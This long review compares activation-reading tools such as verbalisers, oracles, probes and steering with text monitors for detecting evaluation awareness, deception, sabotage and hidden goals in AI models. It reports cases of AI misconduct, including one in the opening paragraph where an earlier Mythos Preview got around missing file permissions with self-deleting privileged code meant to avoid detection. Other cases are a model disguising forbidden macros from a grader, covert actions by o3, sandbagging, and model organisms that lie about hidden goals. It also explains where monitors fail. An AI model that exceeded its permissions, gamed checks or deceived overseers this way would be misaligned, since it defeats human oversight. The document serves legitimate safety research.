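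Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case of this kind involving an earlier version of the model. The agent lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file that would run with higher privileges, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a technically plausible reason, to keep later file comparisons clean, but the activation verbaliser described the same step as "cleanup to avoid detection". A text monitor could still have raised an alarm because the agent had called its own plan "sneaky", so the activations mainly added evidence about the motive.

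### Suspicion of a test in Mythos Preview

Most of the evidence on what activations add concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because of this recognition, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Evaluation awareness is verbalised if the model mentions it in its reasoning or reply, and unverbalised if it can be detected only in the model's internals.

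Anthropic looked for both in its automated behavioural audits, which put the model through invented scenarios. It first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. It then read the activations at one token in each model turn of the remaining transcripts, the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. The verbaliser described those activations, and a grader checked each description for statements such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

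The audits showed no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness in 7.6%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a wiki page about the results, splits the 7.6% into 6.5% of turns with unverbalised awareness only, 0.8% with verbalised awareness only, and 0.3% with both. Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed about six in seven of the turns that Anthropic counted as aware.

The verbaliser detected awareness in only about a quarter of the 1.1% of turns in which the model mentioned a test. In some of the turns it missed, the model may have begun to suspect a test only after the colon. Either way, 6.5% could be an undercount.

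The verbaliser could also produce false alarms. As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code, containing about 2,700 turns. The verbaliser's descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, and the model never mentioned a test. That low rate is reassuring, but ordinary programming is very different from a scenario about shutdown or nuclear material, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

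Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The published rates come from the verbaliser, though Anthropic is more confident in the cases that both methods flagged. In one of these, the model was acting as a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace and refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, but the verbaliser produced the phrase "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

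### How a model learns to describe activations

The verbaliser is one half of a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Nobody has a correct description of an activation to train a verbaliser on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) addresses this problem by translating the activation into words and back again, then checking how much of the original is preserved.

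The verbaliser takes an activation vector $h$ from the target model and writes a description $z$. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector, giving $R(z)$. Training tries to make the average squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Both models start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where $h$ was read. Without further training, the verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

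Reinforcement learning comes next. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor come closer to the original. The reconstructor trains at the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress with the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

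Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The result is a few short snippets of text about one token, together totaling up to about 500 tokens. At that length, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens, so researchers usually read a sample.

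Some of these descriptions have led to discoveries the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples.

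In another case, Opus 4.6 called a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Judging from the transcript alone, the model could have been deliberately misreporting the tool's output. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers interpret these as the model registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive. A separate method that traces which internal features affect an answer supported this explanation.

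### What the 16% figure counts

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a May summary of this research, reports signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. Claude never mentioned its suspicion in that test. The 16% can't be compared directly with the 6.5% in the Mythos Preview audits, because it comes from an older model, Opus 4.6, and measures something different.

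| Model and material | Share with signs of awareness in the activations | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, audit scenarios | 6.5%, excluding turns that also mention a test | Turns, read at one token each |
| Mythos Preview, internal Claude Code use | 0.3% | Turns, read at one token each |
| Opus 4.6, destructive-coding test | 16% | Transcripts, read at 50 random tokens each |
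| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark) | 26% | Transcripts, read at 50 random tokens each |
| Opus 4.6, internal Claude Code use | 4% | Transcripts, read at 50 random tokens each |
| Opus 4.6, conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% | Transcripts, read at 50 random tokens each |

For Opus 4.6, a transcript counted as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions showed awareness. If the cases were independent, a sign of awareness in just 0.35% of descriptions would be enough to mark 16% of transcripts:

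$$1 - (1 - 0.0035)^{50} \approx 0.16$$

The figure would rise with the number of tokens read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the numbers only to compare tests or conditions.

The results are fairly convincing as a comparison. The 4% for Claude Code comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat it as a rough noise floor. Measured awareness was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a question from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or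 stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The exception was a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. One reason is that a random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a reply of several thousand. But even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the remark showed no awareness, so the tool can miss a suspicion even as the model is writing it down.

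### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

An NLA's output can also include invented details. One NLA produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" for a couplet about a man and a carrot, though the phrase appeared nowhere in the text. Errors about the transcript are easy to catch, but there is usually nothing to check an invented thought or motive against.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA's false claims about a text were usually related to its subject. When the text concerned Korean historical records, for example, an NLA might name the wrong chronicle. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. This is sensible, but it offers less protection against a wrong theme that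 sounds plausible, such as "this is a safety test", which could fit almost any odd scenario.

Denamganaï traces the problem to the training objective. Training rewards the verbaliser for helping the reconstructor find the right vector, but does not require the description to rule out a similar but false one. Denamganaï tested this on one published NLA by giving the reconstructor pairs of descriptions and checking which one brought it closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time.

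That second result comes from 35 comparisons and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is only about one and a half standard errors from the 50% expected by chance. The test also assumed that the NLA's original description was true, which may not always have been the case. The false claims were about the content of the conversation, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model was planning are likely to be harder to check, and Denamganaï did not test those.

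### Activation oracles

An NLA describes what it learned to pick out in training, which may not be what an evaluator wants to know. An activation oracle answers specific questions, such as whether the model thinks it is in a test. Researchers train it on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know, often because they put the answer into the model's instructions.

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published work on scaling activation oracles to models with a trillion parameters. It also trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, to predict that model's behaviour and reconstruct its input text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a later Transluce paper, tested the Qwen oracle on problems including sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking. The oracle's average AUROC was 0.796, slightly below a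 text monitor's 0.828.

In the same paper, the researchers also used Qwen's internals by training it to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights and activations. The observer had an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without Qwen's weights, scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the internals helps. However, both larger models did worse than the ordinary text monitor, which had no such training, so they were fairly weak baselines. The researchers also had Qwen work without written reasoning, which made the text monitor's job harder.

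The question put to an activation oracle can itself prompt a wrong answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when asked for specifics. Oracles are trained mostly to predict the words near an activation, so many apparent successes can be explained by the oracle recovering and paraphrasing those words without extracting deeper information. Such paraphrases add nothing for an evaluator who already has the transcript.

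Oracles can also miss flaws in the model they are made from. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but often missed its own. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes a similar failure and finds that the information the oracle failed to report was still present inside it, and that the oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer. This is a serious problem for auditing because a developer would normally build an oracle from the model it wants to check. If the developer has an earlier, trusted version of the model, an oracle made from that version might avoid the problem.

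### Weakening the suspicion and watching what changes

Even a correct description shows only that a model represents an idea, and the idea may not affect what the model does. For example, one of Mythos Preview's training tasks forbade macros, but the model used them anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The verbaliser's descriptions of those tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning about a grader influenced the model's output.

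Steering can test for such an influence. Researchers collect pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether an agent recognises a test. They subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction $v_\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, and then remove some of that direction while the model runs:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell - \alpha\, v_\ell$$

Anthropic tried steering an early version of Mythos Preview with three directions, for awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. As a control, it also used directions from pairs of sentences on unrelated topics, such as a train arriving at a station or leaving it. It scaled the directions so that $\alpha = 1$ matched the average length of an activation vector in the middle layer, and used $\alpha = 0.1$. Stronger steering tended to make the output degenerate.

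Weakening the three directions made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

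The obvious explanation is that Mythos Preview behaves slightly better when it suspects a test. Another possible explanation is that the direction for "this is a test" also partly represents "this user is trying to manipulate me", since the two often occur together in safety tests, as they did in the verbaliser's description of the uranium request. Weakening that direction could then make the model more trusting and more willing to help with misuse, even if it behaved the same in tests as elsewhere. The control using sentences about trains can't rule this out, because it accounts only for the general disruption that steering causes.

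Steering a feature in only one direction can lead to the wrong conclusion about what it does. Anthropic's system card describes a run in which the model was searching for credentials and researchers steered a feature for unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature reduced the search, which would suggest that the feature drives the behaviour. But strengthening it moderately also reduced the search, because the model refused more often.

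An NLA can supply the direction too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's description of one token in the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors, $\Delta$, to the model's activation at that token:

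$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

After the edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did when the researchers added a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

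### Editing the written reasoning of o3

Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a similar causal test on OpenAI's o3 without touching its activations. They edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

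The effect in both directions is strong evidence that this reasoning influenced o3's behaviour. The researchers could also read exactly what they had added or removed, whereas the meaning of a steering direction is always partly a guess. Ordinary customers can't run this experiment because it requires permission to edit the raw reasoning. Apollo uses the experiment to argue that outside evaluators need deeper access.

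Editing the text works only on suspicions that the model has written down. After the edit, o3 could still have recognised the test from the prompt without saying so. If it did, the change from 13.2% to 24.2% would understate the effect of evaluation awareness. For a model like Mythos Preview, whose awareness was mostly unverbalised, there would often be nothing to delete. Steering can work in those cases, but it leaves researchers less certain about what has changed.

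### Why a clean reading does not rule out a hidden goal

Evaluators would most like to know that a model has no hidden goal, but none of these tools can establish that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how well NLAs find a hidden goal that is known to exist. They used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. The hidden goal caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. AI agents had to investigate the model and find the underlying cause.

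Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of investigations, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. That is a real improvement, but an investigation still missed the goal at least 85% of the time. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal like this one. If the investigation has a 15% chance of finding such a goal and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the estimate only to

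$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA that read activations from just before the middle of the model produced descriptions of flaws in the scoring system. NLAs that read from two thirds of the way through often produced descriptions of individual habits but not of the idea that connected them. The researchers knew from earlier work which layers to read, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model would not.

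A goal may also leave no trace in the runs an evaluator examines. If a model misbehaves only after a particular trigger, and no test contains that trigger, its activations may look the same as a harmless model's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, including the trigger for its own backdoor. A probe might still detect such information if its builder knew what to look for.

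## Probes and text monitors tested side by side

Studies that compare white-box and black-box tools on the same models disagree about which work better. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported in October 2026 that their probes caught sabotage by AI agents more reliably than text monitors did. Four months earlier, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a test of lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute, found that probes lost most of their accuracy on models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, while a text monitor that read the models' reasoning still worked well. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated models with hidden flaws and did best with tools that did not read activations. The three studies disagree partly because they tested for quite different things.

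### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison requires the monitors to judge the same cases, and the honest cases to resemble the dishonest ones in every other respect. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that looked for sandbagging in the text of a model's answers. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise which model was writing. A probe could learn a similar shortcut if its honest and deceptive examples came from different versions of a model.

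Both monitors should also run at the same false-positive rate, with thresholds that don't depend on the test cases. Mistakes in setting a threshold can change a study's main result. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that a probe from Apollo caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%.

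A fair comparison also includes how much computation each monitor uses. Because a probe adds so little, an operator might choose it even if a text monitor caught slightly more, and use the saved computation to examine the most suspicious runs more closely.

The last condition is whether the text monitor sees the chain of thought. In METR's SHUSHCAST experiment, monitors caught far more of GPT-5's side tasks when they could read its reasoning. A probe that outperforms an action-only monitor could therefore do worse than the same monitor with access to the reasoning. FAR.AI compared its probes only with action-only monitors because it expects the reasoning of future models to become less useful for monitoring. That is a legitimate reason, but the comparison doesn't match the choice an outside evaluator faces today, because a developer willing to share activations would probably share the raw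 reasoning too.

### What a probe adds to a text monitor

An operator doesn't have to choose one monitor. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed in 2025 that researchers judge a probe by its black-to-white boost, which is how much a text monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores:

$$\text{boost} = \text{performance}(\text{text and probe scores}) - \text{performance}(\text{text alone})$$

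Adding a weak probe to a text monitor can greatly improve detection if the probe catches runs that the monitor misses. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 bad runs and a probe catches only 60, including 15 that the text monitor missed. Together they could catch 95, though combining them would also add false alarms unless the operator raised the thresholds. A better probe that caught 75 runs, all of which the text monitor also caught, would leave the total at 80.

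Adding a probe's score can also make a monitor less accurate, because a misleading score can cause the monitor to abandon a correct judgement. Denamganaï reports that Parrack and colleagues found only a weak boost overall, and a negative one on the only dataset where the visible text was enough to tell whether the model was being truthful. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) adds that Parrack and colleagues' tests confirmed that the probes responded to spurious correlations.

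A lie-detection contest in July 2026 produced a similar result with newer models. According to EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, 19 teams tried to detect lies by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, a team's detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model, and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen3.5 9B, as a judge. EleutherAI had the judge answer the user's question from its own knowledge, break the suspect's reply into factual claims, and decide whether the reply was honest.

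Its white-box entry added two signals to this method. The first came from showing the suspect model its own conversation as if from an auditor's point of view, asking whether the final reply was honest, and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The second was a linear probe, used only if the transcript contained tool calls and the judge found no factual claims to check. These additions raised the average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. AUROC rose on five of the six combinations of model and dataset and fell from 0.923 to 0.905 on the sixth. The team that overtook EleutherAI on the last day had a similar gap, scoring roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track.

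EleutherAI's result doesn't isolate the value of reading activations, because the self-evaluation needed only token probabilities. The team had good reason to limit the probe to a few cases. When it later ran five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets, each did significantly worse than guessing on at least one dataset, giving honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

The clearest positive boost comes from misuse detection, where Anthropic's jailbreak probe and text classifier worked better together than apart.

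### FAR.AI's test on sabotage

FAR.AI had already argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that white-box methods were more promising than black-box monitoring. For its October study, it assembled the FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) dataset, which has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts either something established earlier in the conversation or a widely known fact. Labeling falsehoods this way avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what a model believes, and lets researchers reuse the same labels for different models.

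About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The first reply and the follow-up answer can each be honest or deceptive, and FIBS includes all four combinations, so a probe can't succeed just by associating "yes" or "no" with lying. Another 18% come from models playing deception games, lying under pressure or continuing a conversation in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

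They trained four types of probe on this data, all reading activations from six layers:

| Probe | How it combines activations | Trained parameters for Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Scores one token at each layer, then averages the layers | About 25,000 |
| MLP ensemble | Does the same with a small neural network at each layer | 6.3 million |
| EFC | Joins the layers, then uses the average over many tokens and how the values vary together | 3.2 million |
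| Axial | Uses a small transformer that looks across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million |

The researchers then tested the probes on agents with a legitimate main task. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. The two test environments were SHADE-Arena, with 14 scenarios and 700 runs per agent, and BashArena, with 628 main tasks and 3,140 runs. The probes scored every step using a yes-or-no question added after the tool call. A separate language model identified the first step of the side task. Every step from then on counted as bad, even if it was innocent, so a monitor with less than 100% recall may still have detected every side task.

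On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best action-only monitor. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The gap was much larger at a low false-positive rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B and 1% of harmless steps were flagged, the EFC probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor built on Kimi K3. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe also did better than the agent did when monitoring its own transcript.

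The comparison with commercial models is less one-sided. The table shows the share of bad steps caught on SHADE-Arena:

| Agent | Best probe at 1% false positives | Best commercial text monitor at 1% | Same probe at 5% | Best commercial text monitor at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% (EFC) | No usable threshold | 93.6% | 77.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% (linear) | No usable threshold | 78.9% | 88.9% (Claude Haiku 5.5) |
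| Kimi K3 | 64.5% (EFC) | 65.1% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 89.2% | 92.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

Blocked requests put the commercial monitors at a disadvantage. Because the transcripts contained simulated attacks, the providers' safety systems or the models themselves sometimes refused to process them. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 5% of the harmless steps on two agents, so no threshold could bring its false-positive rate down to 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol also gave the maximum score to between 0.9% and 3.1% of harmless steps. These problems would hinder anyone using such models as monitors, but they are weak evidence of how well the models can judge a transcript. A developer monitoring its own agents could presumably turn off the blocking.

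The researchers set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure performance. This guarantees the desired false-positive rate in the test but not on new work. They did this for both the probes and the text monitors, so it doesn't clearly favour either, but all the recall figures may be too high. Even if the 1% rate held, the probe would have raised about 170 false alarms in the 700 runs by Qwen3.5-397B, or roughly one for every four runs.

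The best probe also differed between models. EFC was the best on Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra it caught 29.1% of bad steps at the 1% setting, compared with 45.6% for the much simpler linear probe. The linear probe caught 16.4% on Kimi K3. An operator would need labelled test runs from its own agent to know which probe to use.

The wording of the question also affected the results. On SHADE-Arena, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested. That question caused false positives in the longer BashArena runs, so there they asked specifically about a hidden side task. On Qwen3.5-397B, the change raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. The gap between the best probe and the best text monitor on BashArena was only 0.004, small enough to depend on such wording choices.

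Finally, the text monitors received neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. The agents were following instructions to do the side task, and a real saboteur might have no such instructions. If the instructions affected the activations that the probes read, the probes had an advantage they wouldn't have in practice. But they couldn't have succeeded just by detecting the instructions, because the steps before the side task began counted as harmless.

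### Lies about hidden goals

Unlike sabotage, which leaves actions in the transcript, a hidden goal may leave only the model's denial. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms to study this, using seven designs and two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. One organism does worse at maths when someone asks in English, another invents academic citations about AI safety, and others hold a secret belief about the user's gender. Each reasons about the secret in its chain of thought but denies it in its reply.

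Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing groups of model organisms and found limited evidence that such models believed the opposite of what they said, which earlier studies had often assumed. If a model has learned to give a false answer without believing otherwise, a lie detector may be right not to flag it. The researchers therefore looked for the secret belief in the chain of thought and tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates her sentences into French. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of such cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one.

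The researchers compared Apollo's probe, a new probe of their own called Did-You-Lie, and a classifier that reads the model's token probabilities on unrelated yes-or-no questions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie in the last message?" Its training examples include models that admit to lying and models that deny it, so the probe can't rely on the answer itself. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

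| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A text monitor that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. But the researchers had selected transcripts in which the secret was visible in the reasoning, so the test favoured a monitor that could read the reasoning. The result doesn't show how such a monitor would do on a model whose reasoning doesn't reveal the secret.

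Part of the probes' failure came from their thresholds. Apollo's probe still scored the lie higher than the honest reply in about three quarters of pairs, but its threshold, set on ordinary chat, no longer separated the two. The organisms' training also mattered. When the researchers instead gave an ordinary model the gender secret in its system prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Apollo's probe did poorly even then, which suggests that this kind of lie was too different from its training data.

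Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these organisms and one other, and got much better results. AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, and 81% and 83% on the two gender organisms. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. With the reasoning removed, an action-only monitor would have had no evidence to tell the cases apart, but the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

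These results do not show that probes can replace a monitor that reads the reasoning, because the researchers kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and the honest denials that it had not.

Most of the benefit was available without a probe. The researchers also measured how likely the model was to admit or deny the lie when asked whether it had responded truthfully. Ranking replies by these probabilities gave a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe. A model trained to say "yes" can still be slightly more likely to say "no" when "yes" would be a lie. For this task, an evaluator with grey-box access to token probabilities might do about as well as one with access to activations.

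The probe performed worst on the organism that underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when it isn't doing maths. This explanation is risky, because a researcher could say the same about any lie that a detector misses, but the AUROC did rise to 93% when Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the bad maths into the conversation. The explanation also fits Cooney and colleagues' finding that these models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. The belief may be active when the model works on a maths problem but not when an auditor asks about the goal.

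FAR.AI trained the eighth organism to test this idea more directly. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model promoted a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. An auditor who asked about the goal only under the free-customer prompt would have seen little sign of it, even though the model still had it.

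### Investigating a model without knowing the flaw

In both of these studies, the researchers could ask about a specific kind of misconduct, but an auditor often doesn't know what to ask. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted the behaviours with either example conversations or fictional documents describing the model, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess.

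An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to investigate each model and finish with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With nothing but ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The researchers then gave it one additional tool at a time. The most successful were three black-box tools in which another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the target:

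- 58.0% with prompts that the target continued as plain text
- 53.2% with prompts that made the target write the user's side of a conversation
- 51.6% with prompts that supplied the beginning of the target's reply

These tools work without access to activations, but they require control over how the input reaches the model, which ordinary customers of a closed model may not have.

The white-box tools included activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Steering the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the target often confessed to misconduct it hadn't committed and the agent pursued the false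 lead.

Good evidence didn't always lead the investigating agent to a correct answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It also affected black-box tools. When the agent had to write its own prompts for plain-text continuation, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its investigations, and this version of the tool gave no overall improvement. The large gains came only when another model wrote the prompts.

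AuditBench is therefore partly a test of how well the researchers packaged each tool. They put substantial work into filtering the white-box tools' output, but a more capable agent or better packaging could change the ranking. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms as a monitoring test does, because nine wrong guesses aren't penalized if the tenth is right. Its results are evidence against the claim that access to a model's internals will generally make an auditor more successful. They don't contradict FAR.AI's narrower finding about sabotage, because none of AuditBench's tools was a trained deception probe.

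### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the behaviour each test targeted. In the sabotage test, the agent had just acted when the probe read its activations, and the question described the misconduct fairly closely. In the hidden-goal tests, the relevant belief might not have been active. In AuditBench, the auditing agent had to work out what to look for before a tool could help. Natarajan and colleagues had already found that probes do better when they are built for a particular kind of deception.

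Training data also matters, although the evidence is mixed. Apollo's probe and the Did-You-Lie probe learned from narrow sets of simple facts. FAR.AI's probes learned from a far more varied set, and their performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the researchers added data, up to the full dataset. By contrast, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's experiment, training on more kinds of lie didn't improve detection of unfamiliar kinds. Detectors transferred mainly between tasks that looked similar, such as from denying an ability to draw with text characters to playing chess badly on purpose. FAR.AI may have succeeded through scale, since Hopkins and colleagues used about 5,000 examples for each group of lies and mostly smaller models. Alternatively, FAR.AI's test lies may have been closer to its training data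 than they appear.

Probes catch less on small models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the EFC probe caught 14.0% of bad steps on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, 46.2% on one with 9 billion and 74.7% on one with 27 billion. It did no better on the 397-billion-parameter model. Cooney and colleagues similarly found that, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four of their detectors, including the text monitor, were better at catching prompted lies by more capable models. But model size can't explain why FAR.AI and the UK institute got different results on hidden goals, because both tested model organisms built from the same 27-billion-parameter model. Differences in the probes, the questions, the choice of cases and the measure of success are more likely explanations.

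Text monitors improve with size too. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, when simply prompted, could identify lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Comparing a new probe with a small or badly prompted text monitor can easily exaggerate the benefit of white-box access.

Denamganaï's rule is that activations can help only where the transcript doesn't already settle the answer. That rule concerns the information available in the transcript, and a particular text monitor may not detect all of it. The side tasks in SHADE-Arena were visible in the agents' actions, yet the FAR.AI probes still detected them better than some text monitors did. A probe can be useful in such cases because it needs less compute, or because a real text monitor misses things that an ideal one would catch.

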